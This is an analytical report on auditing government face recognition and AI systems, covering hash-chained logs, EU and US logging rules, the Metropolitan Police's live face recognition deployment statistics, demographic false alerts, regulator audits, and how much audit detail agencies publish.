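A *hash function* turns a record of any length into a short code. Changing one character of the record changes the code completely, and a good function makes it impractical to find another record with the same code. An agency can use hashes to link its records in a chain:

1. The system writes the first record and calculates its hash, *h*₁.
2. For each later record, it joins the record to the previous hash and hashes the two together, so *h*ₙ = *H*(recordₙ ‖ *h*ₙ₋₁).
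3. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to an outside body, which keeps it.
4. An auditor later recalculates the chain and compares the results with the hashes the outside body kept.

Changing the threshold in record 500 from 0.80 to 0.70 changes *h*₅₀₀ and every hash after it. The outside copies are essential because an operator who controlled the whole log could otherwise alter a record and recalculate the rest of the chain. With hourly copies, the operator has at most an hour to do this unnoticed.

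A chain can't show that a record was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything. An auditor can look for omissions by sending unannounced test cases through the live system and checking that each one appears in the log.

### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. For remote biometric identification, it sets a minimum list:

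- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Providers and users must keep the logs for at least six months.

This list would help resolve a disputed match, but it omits the model version, threshold and score. The Act's general duty to log events that reveal risks might cover them. The list also omits images that produced no match, so an auditor relying on it couldn't find people the system missed. The amendment that postponed Article 15 also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

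US agencies choose logging controls from NIST SP 800-53, the same catalogue they use for security authorisation. Its audit controls require each record to show what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and who was involved. Others cover accurate clocks, regular review and protection of the logs. For systems whose compromise would do severe harm, the standard selection includes cryptographic protection. These controls are in force, but NIST wrote them for information systems in general, and an assessor can pass a log that contains no scores or thresholds.

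OMB sets more specific rules for security logs. In its 2021 memorandum, *M-21-31*, it told agencies to keep most logs for 30 months. According to Splunk's *What is OMB M-21-31?*, each entry needed details such as a timestamp, device identifier, session number and network addresses. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that GAO found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for the advanced level of logging. The agencies blamed staff shortages and technical difficulties, among other things.

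In May 2026, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14) rescinded those rules. It argues that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for twelve. If an agency discovers an intruder 14 months after the break-in, it may already have deleted the logs showing how the intruder got in. The shorter period is easier to defend if agencies comply with it, because the 30-month rule provided little protection when most agencies failed to meet it.

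The deadlines run from the publication of detailed guidance by CISA. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, dates that to 20 August 2026, which gives these dates:

| Level | Due | Equipment whose logs must be searchable | Protection of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 December 2026 | 50% | None specified |
| 2 | 16 February 2027 | 80% | Encrypted in storage |
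| 3 | 6 July 2027 | 90% | Encrypted in storage and transit, and regularly hashed |
| 4 | No date | 95% | Tighter control over access and deletion |

Level 3 doesn't require a hash chain or an outside copy of the hashes, so an administrator who could change both the logs and the hashes might still hide an alteration. The memorandum is also inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable, since its baseline is six months but Level 3 requires only three.

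OMB requires logs that support monitoring of intrusion detector alerts, and agencies must give logs to CISA and the FBI on request after a suspected break-in. OMB doesn't require the logs to include model versions, thresholds or scores, and national security systems are exempt. CISA's guidance includes a self-assessment of whether a logging plan works, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. An agency could use it to check whether it could reconstruct an attack its detector missed.

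### The Metropolitan Police's record

London's Metropolitan Police publishes one of the more detailed public records of live face recognition. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment's threshold, watchlist size, estimated number of faces seen, number of alerts and their outcomes. The nearly 300 deployments from 6 January to 16 October total about 4.6 million faces, 2,900 alerts, 1,500 arrests and 17 confirmed false alerts.

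The Met calculates its false alert rate by dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned. For these months the rate was about 0.0004%, or one in 270,000. Over the same period, 0.6% of alerts were false. The first figure measures the risk to a passer-by, and the second measures how often an alert sent to an officer is wrong. In Harlesden on 9 April, for example, the cameras scanned 5,998 faces and raised nine alerts, one of them false, which gave a published rate of 0.016% even though 11% of the alerts were wrong.

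Both rates have fallen sharply. South West Londoner reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

The count of 17 false alerts excludes about 50 that the Met classes as true but unconfirmed, presumably because officers never established who the person was. If half of those were wrong, the number of false alerts would more than double, but it would still be tiny compared with the number of faces scanned.

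At least six rows don't add up. Seven alerts in Bromley on 29 September and three at King's Cross on 16 May are not classified as true or false, though seven of the ten led to arrests. The Met printed a false alert rate of 0.00008% for one deployment in Uxbridge, a hundredth of the correct figure. These errors don't change the overall results, but a spreadsheet formula would have caught them before publication.

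#### People the cameras missed

The published record can't show how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the system recognised 89% of listed volunteers. At that rate, the Met's roughly 2,860 true alerts would imply about 350 misses. At 70%, they would imply about 1,200, but the record would be the same. The Met now uses a threshold of 0.64, stricter than the 0.6 used for the 89% figure, so the miss rate is probably higher. The record also omits the model version, so readers can't tell whether the laboratory tested the same software.

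Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that a trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but produced one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. At the Met's rate of about one arrest per 3,100 faces, scanning that many would have led to about 160 arrests. The rail police may have had a much shorter watchlist, few wanted people may have used those stations, or the cameras may have missed them. The police could have tested the third explanation by adding volunteers' photos to the watchlist and having the volunteers walk past the cameras.

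#### Who the false alerts affected

The 2026 record has no demographic breakdown, but the Metropolitan Police published one for September 2024 to September 2025 in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). According to that report, the cameras scanned over three million faces that year and produced ten false alerts, and police made 962 arrests. Officers spoke to six of the people falsely flagged, each for under five minutes, and arrested none of them.

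Eight of the ten false alerts were for black people. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that the Met noted the sample was very small and said any imbalance was "not statistically significant". Whether the Met is right depends on the make-up of the crowds its cameras scanned. At the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were black. If the crowds had matched that figure, eight or more of ten false alerts would be for black people only about four times in a million. If half the people scanned were black, the chance would be about 5%. The Met places its cameras in particular areas, so the crowds may well have differed from the city as a whole, but they would have had to differ a great deal for the Met's claim to hold.

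Even a statistically significant imbalance wouldn't prove that the algorithm treats groups unequally, because a group with more people on the watchlist tends to get more false matches, as in NIST's gallery. Police could separate the two causes by publishing the make-up of the watchlist and an estimate of the crowd's, and by testing the software with equal numbers from each group.

### What outside bodies have found

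Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has audited police use of face recognition. Winson reported in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that audits of five forces produced 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted or partially accepted. The total gives little idea of how serious the problems were, because it counts advice on best practice together with recommendations to correct failures to comply with the law. A force could also partially accept an important recommendation but leave out the hardest part.

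Forces also keep different records. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has nearly the same columns as the Met's but leaves out the threshold. If Manchester had fewer false alerts per face than London, readers couldn't tell whether its software was better or its threshold was stricter.

Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition in court and lost. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force called the judgment a victory for public safety and cited 12 false alerts in the previous year. The judges ruled that the policy was lawful but did not audit the system's error rates.

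In 2020, the US GAO reported on CBP's face matching of passengers boarding international flights. CBP had met its accuracy requirements but not its goal of photographing 97% of passengers, because airlines didn't consistently include the photograph in boarding. GAO recommended a process to alert programme staff when performance fell below the required level, which is the kind of automatic check that an audit can run in real time. CBP had also audited the privacy practices of only one of its more than 20 airline partners. The findings are six years old, so they are less useful for judging CBP's performance now than for showing how easily a programme can grow faster than its auditing.

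The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, studied TSA's use of face matching at airport checkpoints. Its staff published a report in May 2025 recommending that participation stay voluntary. The board could not vote on the report because it had lost its quorum in January, when President Trump removed three members. Auditors whom the government can dismiss are in a weak position to criticise its systems.

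### Re-testing when the images are gone

Auditors would like to keep every image so that they can repeat disputed comparisons, but privacy rules limit what can be kept. In the login rules, Temoshok and colleagues require services to erase biometric samples promptly after the permitted uses. The Met immediately deletes the biometrics of passers-by who don't match its watchlist. Prompt deletion makes sense because people can't replace a stolen face as they would a password, and a store of passers-by's faces would also show where they had been. But if an agency learns in November that its software had been wrongly rejecting older users, it can't re-run October's logins to find out how many were affected.

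An agency can keep less than everything and still allow some re-testing:

| What the agency keeps | What an auditor can still check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, image quality and settings, without images | Drift, changed thresholds and near misses | Whether a particular decision was right |
| Images from volunteers who consent | Error rates for old and new models | How far the volunteers resemble other users |
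| Images from disputed decisions until the dispute ends | Whether those decisions were right | Errors that nobody disputes |
| A small random sample, held by an outside body for a fixed time | Errors that nobody noticed | Rare errors that the sample misses |

The last option reveals the most but intrudes on people who have done nothing to attract attention, so it needs a clear legal basis and a firm deletion date. TSA has used a version of it. The agency normally deletes checkpoint photos after the match, but it keeps some for a limited time where DHS scientists are evaluating the technology, and posts signs to tell passengers.

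For login systems, testing consenting volunteers and preserving disputed images would probably be enough for an audit. Street cameras are harder to audit because nobody can ask a crowd for consent, but police can put volunteers on a test watchlist and count how often the system misses them, without keeping images of strangers' faces.

An agency can erase an image without breaking a tamper-evident log if the system stores the image separately and puts only its hash in the chain. A hash of the image alone would let an auditor check whether a copy produced later matches the original, but it would also let anyone with a copy use the log to confirm where the image had been. To prevent this, the system should add a random number to the image before hashing it, and erase that number with the image.

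### How much to publish

Operators fear that publishing weaknesses will help attackers, while critics object that outsiders can't check withheld results. Federal policy gives some weight to both concerns. OMB tells agencies in M-25-21 to release their custom-built AI code publicly where practicable, but exempts code whose release would create an identifiable risk to the security of an agency's systems.

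Secrecy can go further than security requires. Computer Weekly reported that the published summary of an earlier ICO audit of the South Wales and Gwent police forces listed each recommendation's priority and whether it concerned live or retrospective searches, but gave no specifics. The police welcomed the audit as independent assurance, but readers of the summary couldn't judge how much assurance the audit provided, because an urgent recommendation might have concerned missing paperwork or an unmeasured error rate.

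Agencies have a strong reason to keep a working attack secret, because someone who learns which mask passes a liveness check, or which change hides malware from a detector, can use it the same day. An agency should withhold the method until the vendor has fixed the weakness, with a deadline so that the vendor can't delay indefinitely. If no fix exists, the agency can still publish how many serious weaknesses remain unfixed and for how long, and give the details to an auditor with security clearance.

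Overall error rates are much less useful to an attacker. A wanted man who reads that cameras miss 11% of people doesn't learn how to make them miss him. The Met has published its threshold and watchlist size for every deployment this year, and the alerts still led to about 1,500 arrests. Error rates for particular kinds of fake or malware are more sensitive because they show an attacker where to start, so an agency could reasonably delay publishing them.

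Someone with the power to demand the full records has to decide whether an agency is withholding too much. In November 2026, the British government set out plans for a law on face recognition and a single oversight body with compliance powers. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, had asked for powers of audit, inspection and compliance. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked who would judge whether each application works and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. He had also seen police forces using live face recognition in different ways, and the government has yet to explain how national technical standards will emerge.
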